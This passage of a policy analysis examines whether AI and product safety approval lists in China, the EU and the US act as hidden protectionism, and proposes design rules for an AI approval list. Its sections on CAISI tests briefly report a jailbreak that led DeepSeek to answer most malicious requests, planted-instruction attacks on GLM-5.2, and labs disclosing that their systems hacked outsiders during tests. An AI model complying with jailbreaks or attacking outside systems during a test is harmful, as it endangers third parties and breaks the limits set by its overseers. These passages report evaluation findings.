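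Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects the task force to let the six companies form a self-regulatory body, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he warns that nobody will trust the companies if they both define safety and judge themselves. The stockbrokers' body has thousands of members and an independent board. An AI body of six large American companies would have neither unless it admitted others. Stigler's theory gives a reason to expect that its rules would suit its members. Nguyen suggests adding AI users, public-interest groups and allied governments' testing institutes to the body.

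### China's registration of public AI services

China's scheme controls much more of the market. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials test the service and can refuse it, so the register works as an approval list, although they call it a filing. Companies that use a model only internally don't need to register it.

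A technical document from 2024 set out the tests, and a national standard with similar tests replaced it in November 2025. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The 5 percent limit stops companies from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

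The questions cover 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers, which most governments would recognise as harms. But the first group of risks concerns violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image. Many foreign models would fail those questions without extra training, even if they were safe in other respects. The US "unbiased AI" terms also combine political and quality requirements, but they apply only to government purchases, so an American company can still sell a model that breaks them to other customers.

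By the end of 2025, China's regulator had registered 748 services. Baidu's Ernie Bot was among the first, in August 2023, and Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek are also registered, but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not. Their absence doesn't prove discrimination, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and Anthropic also refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies abroad. Apple is a more useful case because it sells millions of iPhones in China and wanted AI features there. It chose Alibaba as its partner for those phones, although it relies on its own models and OpenAI's elsewhere.

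The 2024 document also contained a less visible barrier, a requirement that companies building public services on someone else's model use a registered one. A start-up in Shanghai could therefore not build a public chatbot on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, even if the finished chatbot passed every test. If the regulator tests the finished service, the condition on the underlying model adds little safety. The extra burden falls mainly on foreign developers, who have few registered models, and the condition gives Chinese start-ups a reason to build on Chinese models.

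### The EU's postponed assessments

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates how AI is used. It classes AI as high-risk when it helps decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a university place, or when it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device. Before selling such a system, the maker must show that it meets requirements on data quality, accuracy, cybersecurity, record-keeping and human oversight. The maker then marks the product as compliant and, for most systems used in decisions about people, must register it in an EU database.

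For most of those systems, the maker does the conformity assessment itself. No official has to approve the result, though authorities can inspect it later and fine the company. Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need a third-party assessor unless they follow harmonised European standards. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the outside assessment those products already need.

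A foreign maker takes the same steps as a European one and must also appoint a representative in the EU. Self-assessment is a small burden compared with the two or three years FedRAMP once took. The main risk to trade comes from outside assessment, because the EU accepts assessors from another country only if it has an agreement with that country. A Korean maker of medical AI may therefore have to repeat in Europe a test it has passed at home.

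The requirements were due to apply to decisions about people from August 2026 and to products from August 2027. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European standards explaining how to comply were late. Without them, companies would have had to guess what was good enough, which is hardest for small firms without specialised lawyers.

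The delay also helps companies that are already selling, because systems on the market before the new dates don't have to comply unless their makers change the design significantly. Suppose compliance costs $100,000. A French company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 pays nothing until it redesigns its product, while a Brazilian company that launches a similar product in January 2028 has to pay the full amount. The exemption applies regardless of nationality, but companies already established in Europe are more likely to be ready in time. It also leaves older systems unassessed for years, although they may be just as likely to reject good applicants.

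The Act has no approval step for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6. Their developers must document them, and developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. A company can therefore release a frontier model in Europe without advance approval under the Act, provided its own government lets it export the model.

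## Measuring whether a list is protectionist

ChatGPT's absence from China's AI register is weak evidence of bias, and simple counts from other lists are just as easy to misread. Outsiders rarely see an authority's test results or internal reasoning, but they can often find out which suppliers were approved, when, and how their products performed afterwards. Researchers have developed several ways to use this information, mostly by studying bail courts, police searches and patent offices, where officials make thousands of similar decisions.

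### Why approval rates mislead

Suppose the alarm ministry receives 100 domestic and 100 foreign models and knows the chance that each will fail dangerously. Of the domestic models, 60 have a 1 percent risk and 40 have a 4 percent risk. Of the foreign models, 20 have a 1 percent risk, 30 have 4 percent and 50 have 9 percent. The ministry approves every model with a risk below 5 percent. It therefore approves all the domestic models and half the foreign ones, although it applies the same cutoff to both groups.

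A lower approval rate for foreign models than for domestic ones may reflect bias or a difference in quality. Comparing foreign and domestic models of similar quality would show which, but usually only the ministry knows their quality. Foreign models can also have a high approval rate despite a barrier, if the cost of applying has deterred all but the best foreign makers.

### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed testing for discrimination by looking at what happens after a decision. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains his idea with bank loans. If a bank lends only to exceptionally reliable minority applicants, those borrowers will repay more often than white borrowers. Likewise, if approved foreign products fail less often than approved domestic ones, the authority may be setting a higher bar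 for foreign suppliers.

Suppose the ministry quietly applies a 2 percent limit to foreign models and keeps the 5 percent limit for domestic ones. It approves only the 20 safest foreign models, whose average risk is 1.0 percent. The domestic models average 2.2 percent, because 60 of them have a risk of 1 percent and 40 have a risk of 4 percent. The analyst can find this gap by counting failures, without knowing either limit.

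But the average also depends on how many products fall far below the limit, so a gap can appear even when the limit is the same for everyone. Simoiu and colleagues call this problem infra-marginality. In the table, the domestic figures are the same as before, with all 100 models approved at an average risk of 2.2 percent, and only the foreign figures change.

| Foreign models at 1%, 4% and 9% risk | Limit for foreign models | Approved | Average risk of approved models | Riskiest approved model | Outcome test |
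|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 50 | 2% | 20 | 1.0% | 1% | Correct alarm |
| 20, 30, 50 | 5% | 50 | 2.8% | 4% | Correctly no alarm |
| 45, 5, 50 | 5% | 50 | 1.3% | 4% | False alarm |

In the last row, the foreign applicants are mostly either very safe or very dangerous, which could easily happen if experienced exporters and careless newcomers apply to the same list. The ministry rejects the dangerous models under the same rule it applies at home, so the approved ones look suspiciously good. Simoiu and colleagues found that the outcome test could also mislead in real data on 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina.

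In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) combined the two simple tests into one that raises an alarm only if a group has both a lower approval rate and better results after approval. They proved that the alarm is always correct under one condition. For the ministry, the condition would be that the foreign share of applicants rises or falls steadily with risk. In the first two rows, foreign models make up 25 percent of applicants at the lowest risk, 43 percent at the middle and 100 percent at the highest, so the condition holds. In the last row the shares are 43, 11 and 100 percent, so the condition fails, and the combined test gives a false alarm too.

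Gaebler and Goel found that the condition roughly held in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police searches. They expect it to hold where members of each group are about equally hard to judge. That is doubtful for approval lists, since regulators often know much less about foreign suppliers than about domestic ones.

### Comparing marginal cases

The remedy is to compare marginal cases, the products that only just got approved. In the table, the riskiest approved domestic model has a 4 percent risk. The riskiest approved foreign model has a 1 percent risk under the biased limit and a 4 percent risk in both fair cases, so this comparison classifies all three cases correctly.

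Outsiders can't see which products were marginal, but they can infer it if some reviewers are stricter than others. Suppose the ministry randomly assigns applications to two reviewers, who each get 1,000 domestic and 1,000 foreign models.

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer | Extra with the lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic models approved | 700 | 800 | 100 |
| Of these, models that failed | 14 | 20 | 6 |
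| Foreign models approved | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| Of these, models that failed | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The extra models that the lenient reviewer approved are the marginal ones. Among these, 6 percent of domestic models failed but only 2 percent of foreign ones, so the reviewers were holding foreign models to a stricter limit. The ordinary outcome test would have shown little difference, because 2.3 percent of all approved domestic models failed and 2.0 percent of foreign ones.

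*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2017) applied this method to judges in Miami and Philadelphia who decided which defendants to release before trial. Among defendants who were only narrowly granted release, white defendants were 18 percentage points more likely than black defendants to be rearrested before their cases ended. Simpler estimates from the same data showed no bias against black defendants. The bias was larger among inexperienced judges, and black judges showed it too, so the paper attributes it more to exaggerated beliefs about risk than to hostility. A regulator that rarely deals with foreign firms could likewise overestimate their risk without intending to protect domestic ones.

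According to *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide for researchers, comparing lenient and strict reviewers requires that authorities assign cases at random and that the choice of reviewer affect results only through the approval decision. The lenient reviewer should also approve nearly everything that the strict one would. Most approval lists have a single committee or divide the work by subject, so outsiders can't compare two reviewers who handle similar cases.

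Strictness can also vary over time. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) describes research showing that about 20 percent of drug approvals come in December, and that drugs approved in surges before holidays and deadlines lead to more hospitalisations and deaths. An analyst could check whether the extra harm is smaller for foreign companies' drugs, which would suggest that regulators still held them to a stricter standard. But regulators approve only a few dozen new drugs a year, so this test would need many years of data.

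*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) points out that marginal comparisons capture bias but not statistical discrimination, in which officials use group membership as a guide to risk. Suppose two router makers have identical records, but officials estimate the risk at 3 percent for one and 6 percent for the other because of its home country. If the limit is 5 percent, they refuse only the second. If the estimate is right on average for makers from that country, the comparison shows no bias, although a harmless firm may lose its market. The analyst then has to ask whether officials could have checked the firm itself at reasonable cost.

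### The same product before several authorities

If nobody records failures, an analyst can look for products that several authorities have judged. Patent offices provide the best data. Like safety authorities, they decide whether local and foreign applicants meet a standard, although a patent is not a safety approval.

Suppose the American and Japanese offices each examine the same 100 American and 100 Japanese inventions. The American office grants patents on 80 of the American inventions and 70 of the Japanese ones. The Japanese office grants patents on 60 and 70, respectively. The American office is 10 points more lenient on average, but each office also grants patents to its own country's applicants 10 points more often than that difference explains. Since both offices examine the same inventions, differences in quality cannot explain the gap.

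de Rassenfosse, Jensen and colleagues (2019), in *Are foreigners treated equally under the TRIPs Agreement?*, applied this method to about 510,000 inventions that applicants had filed in at least two of the world's five largest patent offices. Local applicants were 10.5 to 22.2 percentage points more likely to get a patent. The higher figure comes from inventions on which the offices disagreed, so the advantage was largest in close cases. It was smaller, but did not disappear, where applicants used an international procedure that gives the offices a shared preliminary report.

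Other researchers dispute the cause. Petit, van Pottelsberghe and Gimeno-Fabra (2021) followed patent applications through each stage of examination and found no evidence of national bias at the American, European or Japanese offices. *Discrimination against foreigners in the U.S. patent system* reports that foreign inventions are about 10 percentage points less likely to get a US patent, partly because foreign applicants use different patent agents, have different financial resources and put a different amount of effort into their cases. It found no sign of intentional discrimination. Both findings could be right if officials apply the rules equally but foreign applicants drop out more often or argue their cases less well. In that case, replacing biased officials would not remove the disadvantage.

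### Delay

Delay is easier to measure than bias, but analysts need to separate the time a supplier takes to apply from the time the authority takes to decide. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays Among The FDA* measures the two separately for 241 drugs approved in the United States or the EU between 2014 and 2018. Median review times ranged from 9.2 to 14.1 months across the five jurisdictions. The median gap between a company's first application anywhere and its application to a given regulator ranged from zero in the United States to 18.5 months in Australia. Most of the difference in when patients could get the drugs came from when companies applied.

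Regulators may still be responsible, because companies may apply late, or never, where approval costs too much. Japan had the shortest median review, at 9.2 months, but had received applications for only 119 of the 241 drugs by the end of 2022. Expensive local trials could explain part of this, but so could low prices or a small market. An analyst can narrow down the cause by checking whether companies apply sooner after a country drops a requirement.

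Definitions of approval time also differ. RAPS's *New Research Compares Drug Regulators* gives 210 days as the shortest time to market, for the European regulator, compared with 900 in China. But the European target excludes the time companies spend answering questions, and the median from application to approval there was 14.1 months, or about 430 days. Analysts should also include applications that are still waiting. If an authority decides two foreign applications in six months and leaves eight undecided for two years, the median for decided applications is six months.

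The timing of enforcement can also be a sign of protectionism. The FDA can refuse an import that merely "appears" to break the rules, but has to prove a violation to block a domestic product. *Hidden Protectionism?* (Grundke and Moser, 2016) studied the agency's import refusals from 2002 to 2014. Inspections rose from under 140,000 in 2008 to almost 280,000 in 2011, while unemployment was high. Refusals reduced trade mainly when officials had not tested a sample, and mostly hurt developing countries. The published version (Grundke and Moser, 2019) adds that the quality of imports had not fallen.

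The researchers say their results are consistent with hidden protectionism but don't prove it. Safety concerns are a plausible alternative explanation. In 2007 and 2008, contaminated pet food ingredients and a contaminated blood thinner from China caused deaths in the United States, which gave the FDA good reason to inspect more imports in those years.

### Harm avoided and trade lost

Analysts can also compare the harm a rule prevents with the trade it blocks. A well-known example concerns aflatoxins, cancer-causing poisons that mould produces in nuts and grain. The EU planned a stricter limit than the international one, and *Saving two in a billion* (2001) estimated that this would prevent about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year and cost nine African countries $670 million in exports.

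The EU had about 380 million people, so the stricter limit would have prevented roughly one death every two years, at about $1.3 billion in lost exports per death prevented. Lost sales overstate the harm to exporters, who also save the cost of production. If exporters keep a tenth of their sales as profit, they lose about $125 million per death prevented, still roughly ten times the value US health officials place on preventing a death.

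The trade estimate proved unreliable, however. *Aflatoxin Redux* (Xiong and Beghin, 2010) examined groundnut exports after the limit took effect in 2002 and found no significant effect. The earlier forecast had relied on one survey of national limits for a decade and left out country pairs that did not trade, which made up 88 percent of the records for edible groundnuts. Xiong and Beghin concluded that African supply problems held back exports more than the EU did. Their study does not cover the cereals and dried fruit in the earlier forecast, so the true loss could be anywhere from a small sum to the original $670 million.

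An analyst should therefore give a range, and compare the rule with its best alternative rather than with no rule. A poor ratio doesn't prove excess cost, but it is a good reason to ask why the government wanted such a small gain in safety so much.

### The swap test

The swap test is whether a government would have written the same rule if the leading supplier were domestic. The economists Ronald Fischer and Pablo Serra made this idea precise by defining a non-protectionist standard as the one a planner would choose if all producers were domestic. That planner would count the foreign firms' lost profits as a cost, which a national government has little reason to do.

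In *Are Standards Always Protectionist?*, Marette and Beghin (2007) used this benchmark in a model with equal numbers of domestic and foreign producers. If a stricter standard adds *d* dollars to the cost of each domestic product and *f* dollars to each foreign one, the price rises by (*d* + *f*)/3. Foreign producers therefore lose money on each product if *f* is more than half of *d*, and gain if it is less. Suppose a new alarm standard adds $3 to the cost of each domestic alarm and $2 to each foreign one. The price rises by $1.67, so foreign makers lose 33 cents an alarm, and a government that ignores this loss will choose too strict a standard. If foreign makers can comply for $1, the price rises by $1.33 and they gain 33 cents. A government that ignores this gain tends to choose too loose a standard.

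This result shows that strict standards do not always favour domestic firms. In one version of the model, the government sets a standard so strict that its own producers go out of business.

Analysts rarely know these costs, but they can check whether the list approves domestic suppliers that carry the same risk. For example, France's ownership limits for cloud providers are meant to keep data out of foreign courts' reach, but OVH meets them even though its American affiliate would comply with lawful US requests.

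Comparing industries can also help separate protectionism from other explanations. China IPR's *Update on Research on Technology Protectionism and the Chinese Patent System* (2017) describes a study of more than half a million Chinese patent applications by Gaétan de Rassenfosse and Emilio Raiteri. Foreign firms' chances of a grant were 5 to 15 points lower than expected, but only in technologies that the government considered strategic. Poor translation or unfamiliar lawyers would presumably have hurt foreign applicants in every field, so a gap limited to strategic technologies is stronger evidence of policy.

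The swap test is weakest when the risk is that a hostile foreign government will give the supplier orders, because no domestic firm can pose that risk. The analyst can instead imagine that the leading supplier came from a friendly country. The British ban on new Huawei equipment passes this test, since Britain continued to buy from Sweden and Finland, but the US ban on all new foreign-made routers fails it.

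### Scoring the lists

The next table scores eleven lists and rules on five criteria. A score of 0 means outsiders can see little excess burden on foreign suppliers, 1 means they can see some, and 2 means they can see a clear burden. A question mark means there is too little public information to judge.

- **Criteria:** does the list demand things that safety does not require?
- **Evidence:** do the known facts support the burden, and does foreign proof count?
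- **Scope:** does the list cover products that pose little of the stated risk?
- **Timing:** do foreign suppliers wait longer or get less notice?
- **Appeal:** can a supplier see the reasons and contest them?

| List or rule | Criteria | Evidence | Scope | Timing | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's WAPI rule, 2003–04 | 2: cipher available only through domestic rivals | 1: Wi-Fi's flaw was real, but the cipher was secret | 2: every wireless device | 1: deadline just before the Wi-Fi repair | ?: only diplomacy is on record |
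| US encryption modules (FIPS 140) | 0: open competition chose the cipher | 0: same laboratory tests for all | 0: government data only | ?: slow for all, some Korean waits unexplained | ?: no record of disputes |
| FDA decision on sintilimab | 1: a US firm could use the same comparison | 1: survival data needed, but a smaller trial might have done | 0: a later Chinese drug got through | 1: new trial would take years | 0: public hearing |
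| FDA priority for US-made generics | 2: depends on location | 2: foreign blood tests lose priority | 2: includes drugs in no shortage | 2: imports wait longer by design | ?: no known cases |
| US bans on foreign-made device classes | 2: exemption requires a US factory plan | 2: cited attacks mostly exploited carelessness | 2: allies included | 1: sudden, but only new models | 2: hard to undo in court |
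| FedRAMP, old route | 1: sponsor needed | 0: same controls for all | 0: mainly government data | 1: years of waiting, worse for newcomers | ?: little on refusals |
| France's SecNumCloud | 1: ownership is a rough guide to legal control | 0: foreign data laws are public | 0: required for especially sensitive state data | ?: no comparison of waits | 0: fixed limits are easy to check |
| US order against DeepSeek | 1: similar Chinese firms not named | 1: strong for the app, thin for downloaded models | 2: covers copies on US servers | 2: exceptions probably closed before publication | 1: DeepSeek can sue, others may not |
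| US review of frontier AI models | ?: classified threshold | ?: secret tests | ?: foreign partners unknown | 1: early access for chosen partners | 2: no rights under the order |
| China's AI registration | 2: political tests | ?: results not public | 2: covers the underlying model too | ?: no foreign waits to compare | ?: little on refusals |
| EU rules on high-risk AI | 0: same duties for all | 1: foreign assessors need an agreement | 0: limited to listed uses | 1: older systems exempt | ?: duties not yet in force |

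These scores are judgements, and a reader who gives more weight to dependence on foreign factories would lower several of the scores for the US device bans. Adding up the scores in each row would be misleading, because one severe barrier can close a market by itself. For example, foreign makers could not have sold Wi-Fi equipment in China without the secret cipher, even with a good appeal procedure.

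### What nobody can measure yet

The question marks mostly reflect missing records. Authorities publish lists of approved products but seldom publish refusals, withdrawn applications or the dates when suppliers applied. When the concern is that a supplier might obey a hostile state, the harm is rare and often secret, so there are no failures to count.

Most AI lists are also too short for the outcome test. If a government approved ten foreign and ten domestic AI models, with true failure rates of 1.0 and 2.2 percent, the chance that none of the twenty would fail is about 72 percent. An analyst would need roughly 1,700 approved products in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. China's register, with 748 services at the end of 2025, would be too small even if half of them were foreign. Failure is also harder to define for a chatbot than for an alarm.

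Marginal comparison is no more practical, because outsiders don't know which officials reviewed which model. Comparing how several authorities judge the same model could work on a small scale if government testing institutes published their findings, but the US institute has reportedly stopped publishing its own.

Outsiders can still measure some things, such as the gap between a model's release to trusted partners and its public launch, which was 13 days for GPT-5.6. They can search federal tenders for any that reward or require the NSA review, to check Tillipman's forecast that purchasing will make it compulsory. For China, they could test Chinese and foreign open-weight models with questions on each of the 31 listed risks. If the foreign models did as well as the Chinese ones on privacy and discrimination but failed on "core socialist values", that would show how much of the barrier is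 political. In Europe, the public database of high-risk systems could eventually show how many foreign suppliers register.

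## Design rules for an AI safety approval list

Outsiders could measure bias more easily if a list's rules required the authority to publish its refusals and waiting times. Other design features can also keep a list from gradually starting to protect established or domestic suppliers. Each has drawbacks, and several are harder to apply to AI models than to carbon monoxide alarms.

### Published criteria and secret questions

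The authority should publish what it tests for, how it tests and what score a model needs. Otherwise small and foreign developers can't prepare, and officials can move the threshold to suit a supplier they favour. Publishing test methods is feasible even for dangerous abilities. For example, NIST, the US standards agency, opened its draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to public comment until February 2027. Uplift means how much more people can do with an AI system's help than without it.

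The test questions should stay secret, because models can do better on familiar ones. CAISI, the testing office within NIST, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and found results consistent with this (CAISI, 2026). On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 44 and 60. PortBench tests a different skill, rewriting a program in another language, so familiarity with the public questions may not fully explain the wider gap.

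Developers can also choose which results to report. On the tests that DeepSeek published, its model matched American models about two months old, but CAISI, which chose its tests before it saw any results, put the gap at about eight months. The rules for an approval list should also require the authority to choose its tests before it sees any results, since officials could otherwise pick the tests that a disfavoured supplier fails.

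Test questions are harder to keep secret with closed models. To test one, an assessor usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them. CAISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models this way but ran the Chinese open-weight models on its own servers. An authority therefore needs fresh questions for each round, or a test site that the developer doesn't control. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST began a programme in July that grades models on data it holds back.

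Secret questions also prevent outsiders from checking whether a test measures what the criteria describe. Taylor (2026), who set up the US testing centre and now runs an AI company, wants safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to be "public and interpretable" in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. The authority could meet much of his concern by publishing each set of questions once it stops using them, except any that would teach someone to cause harm.

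### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Under FedRAMP, a cloud provider hires its own assessor, and two of Microsoft's assessors reportedly voiced their doubts only in private. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested an alternative to a similar arrangement. Since 1996, a court order had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they chose and paid. Auditors could lose their licence for false reports, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking and analysing the readings cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors therefore probably skipped some readings.

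Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly moved about half of the 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions to a new system with four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
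3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but repeat readings showed that 59 percent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false readings by about 80 percent. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the choice of auditor.

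The researchers introduced the four parts together, so they could not measure how much each contributed, and they caution that the results may not carry over to other fields. Some false reporting also continued. Under the new system, 39 percent of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the repeat readings.

Gujarat's experience also suggests that officials can publish an AI danger threshold and retest models, instead of keeping the threshold secret so that developers can't aim just below it. Under the old system, auditors there placed 73 percent of dust readings just below the published limit, when only 19 percent belonged there, and the regulator could expose this by measuring again. The rule has worked if a developer aims just below the threshold and its model really stays there. A second assessor with new questions may catch a model that only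 appears to be below it.

Repeat tests are less conclusive for AI than for chimneys, because a model's score depends on how the assessor runs the test. CAISI scored the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 21 percent on a public hacking benchmark in one report and 24 percent in another two weeks later. Assessors should therefore record their settings, and the authority should tolerate small differences. Random assignment requires qualified assessors who don't do other work for the developers, and there are few of them. Testing can also be dangerous. Taylor notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed this summer that their systems had hacked outsiders during tests, so assessors need well-isolated laboratories, which few can afford.

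### Deadlines, fees and expiry dates

A deadline stops officials from delaying unwelcome applications indefinitely. Recent tests show that about a month is realistic for AI. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July. A narrower British and American test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, took a week.

If the authority misses its deadline, it should refund the fee, publish the reason for the delay and assign a new assessor. The delay should not lead to automatic approval, as it did for new drugs in the United States before 1962. Reviewers under time pressure may make mistakes, so the rules should allow one extension.

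Charging fees in proportion to sales would remove much of small sellers' disadvantage. In the alarm case, each maker faced the same $60,000 bill. If the ministry collected the combined $120,000 as a charge on each of the 615,000 alarms the two makers expected to sell over three years, both would pay about 20 cents an alarm, instead of ten cents for the domestic maker and $4 for the foreign one. The foreign maker's bill would fall to about $2,900, and the domestic maker's would rise to about $117,000. The domestic maker could fairly complain that it was paying for its rival's test. A small minimum fee would discourage makers that have no serious plan to sell.

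Expiry dates keep old decisions from protecting established suppliers. A listing should lapse after a year or two, so older products can't stay on sale under easier rules than new ones. Each criterion should lapse too, unless the authority publishes fresh evidence that it still improves safety. The drawback for suppliers would be repeat tests and less certainty.

Restrictions on powerful models need to expire especially quickly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that leading open-weight models now match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Once anyone can download a model with the same abilities, restricting the closed one no longer keeps those abilities from attackers, but it still keeps a useful tool from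 customers who are not on the list.

### Updates and models with no single supplier

A rule that requires a new test only for a new design would miss some large changes in AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 has the same structure as GLM-5.2 but went through more training. Z.ai considered the new model so much better at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the parameters (weights) for two weeks to work on safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

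Full tests after every small update would be slow and would favour developers with large compliance teams. The authority can instead use a short screening test to decide which updates need a full test. Suppose a model solves 40 percent of 400 screening tasks before an update. A rise of up to about seven points could be chance, so the authority would order a full test only after a larger rise. With 40 tasks, the margin would be about 22 points, and the screening would miss many real changes.

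Open-weight models raise a further problem because many firms may offer the same model and its developer may never apply. The list could approve a particular file, identified by a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Any firm could apply, and every firm running an identical copy could then rely on the approval. A firm that modified the model would need a screening test for its version. If the first applicant had to pay the whole cost of approval, firms would wait for one another to apply, as US agencies waited for one another to sponsor cloud providers. Charging everyone who sells services built on the model would avoid that.

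An approval list can control which services a hospital buys, but it can't recall model weights that criminals have downloaded. CAISI warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The best time to test for serious dangers is therefore before the developer publishes the weights. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July, and the British and American institutes published their test results between those dates. Whether testers get such a gap depends on the developer's goodwill, especially when the developer is abroad.

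### Were the US tests of Chinese models fair?

CAISI's reports on Chinese models show how these rules work when the tester's government is competing with the supplier's. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A comparable American model cost 35 percent less to use.

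The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only Chinese models, so the results don't cover French or Canadian ones. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objected that the report blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app and running the downloaded model. According to a repost of the piece, he also pointed out that NIST had found no malicious code or backdoors. These points support a narrower warning about DeepSeek, but they don't prove the model safe or invalidate the jailbreak results.

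CAISI's 2026 reports are more careful, and some of their findings favour the Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), no published attack made the model follow malicious instructions planted in emails or documents. Testers also used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics. Without it, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower.

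CAISI also published the formula it uses to compare models. It treats them like students taking an exam and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. So if DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has about a 75 percent chance.

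The safeguard tests are more open to criticism. CAISI tested American models with their developers' filters on, and Chinese models on its own servers without added filters. It said this matched how each would run in practice, with the Chinese models self-hosted. The comparison is useful to an American firm choosing between a commercial service and a model it would run itself. But it mixes the effects of the model and the filter, and it doesn't show how safe Z.ai's own service is.

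CAISI measured the ability of American models without these filters, so it could have run the safeguard tests on those versions too. It could also have tested the Chinese models with filters added. If GLM-5.2 still answered more dangerous biology questions in both comparisons, the difference would come from the model itself. If adding a filter closed the gap, an approval list could require a filter instead of excluding the model.

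CAISI is also one-sided in which results it publishes. The single-model assessments that NIST has announced since mid-2025 all appear to concern Chinese models. Reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out that summer, despite the reported June instruction to stop publishing assessments. Buyers can therefore read in detail about the weaknesses of Chinese models but must rely mostly on American developers to disclose their own models' weaknesses. Even fair tests can mislead if the authority publishes only the results for foreign suppliers.

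### Accepting another country's results

The United States and Britain have gone furthest towards mutual recognition between AI testing institutes. Their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

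Their separate results agree fairly well too. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a model released four months earlier, which is within the British range of four to seven months. But joint tests don't oblige either government to accept the other's findings, and neither seems to have promised to do so. An international network of institutes has published shared testing practices, which could become the basis for agreements to accept each other's results. As the slow deal on drug factory inspections showed, governments will first want to check one another's laboratories.

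Rivals have less reason to trust each other. The American office, now called CAISSI, has the task of ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards for advanced AI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A Chinese regulator could reasonably doubt that it would report an American model's faults, and an American regulator would have similar doubts about a Chinese laboratory. Neither developers nor governments would want a rival state to examine unreleased models.

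Rivals could still accept measurements they can repeat. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so a Chinese laboratory could run it with CAISI's settings and check the scores. For secret questions, the tester could publish a hash of the question file before the test and release the file a year later, so the rival could check that the tester had not changed the questions after seeing the results. Both sides could then keep their own pass marks and political criteria. A laboratory in a third country that both trusted could test closed models, if their developers agreed. This would work best for dangers that both governments want to prevent, such as help with biological weapons, and worst for hacking, where each may want to hide what it knows.

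### Proposals for the US review

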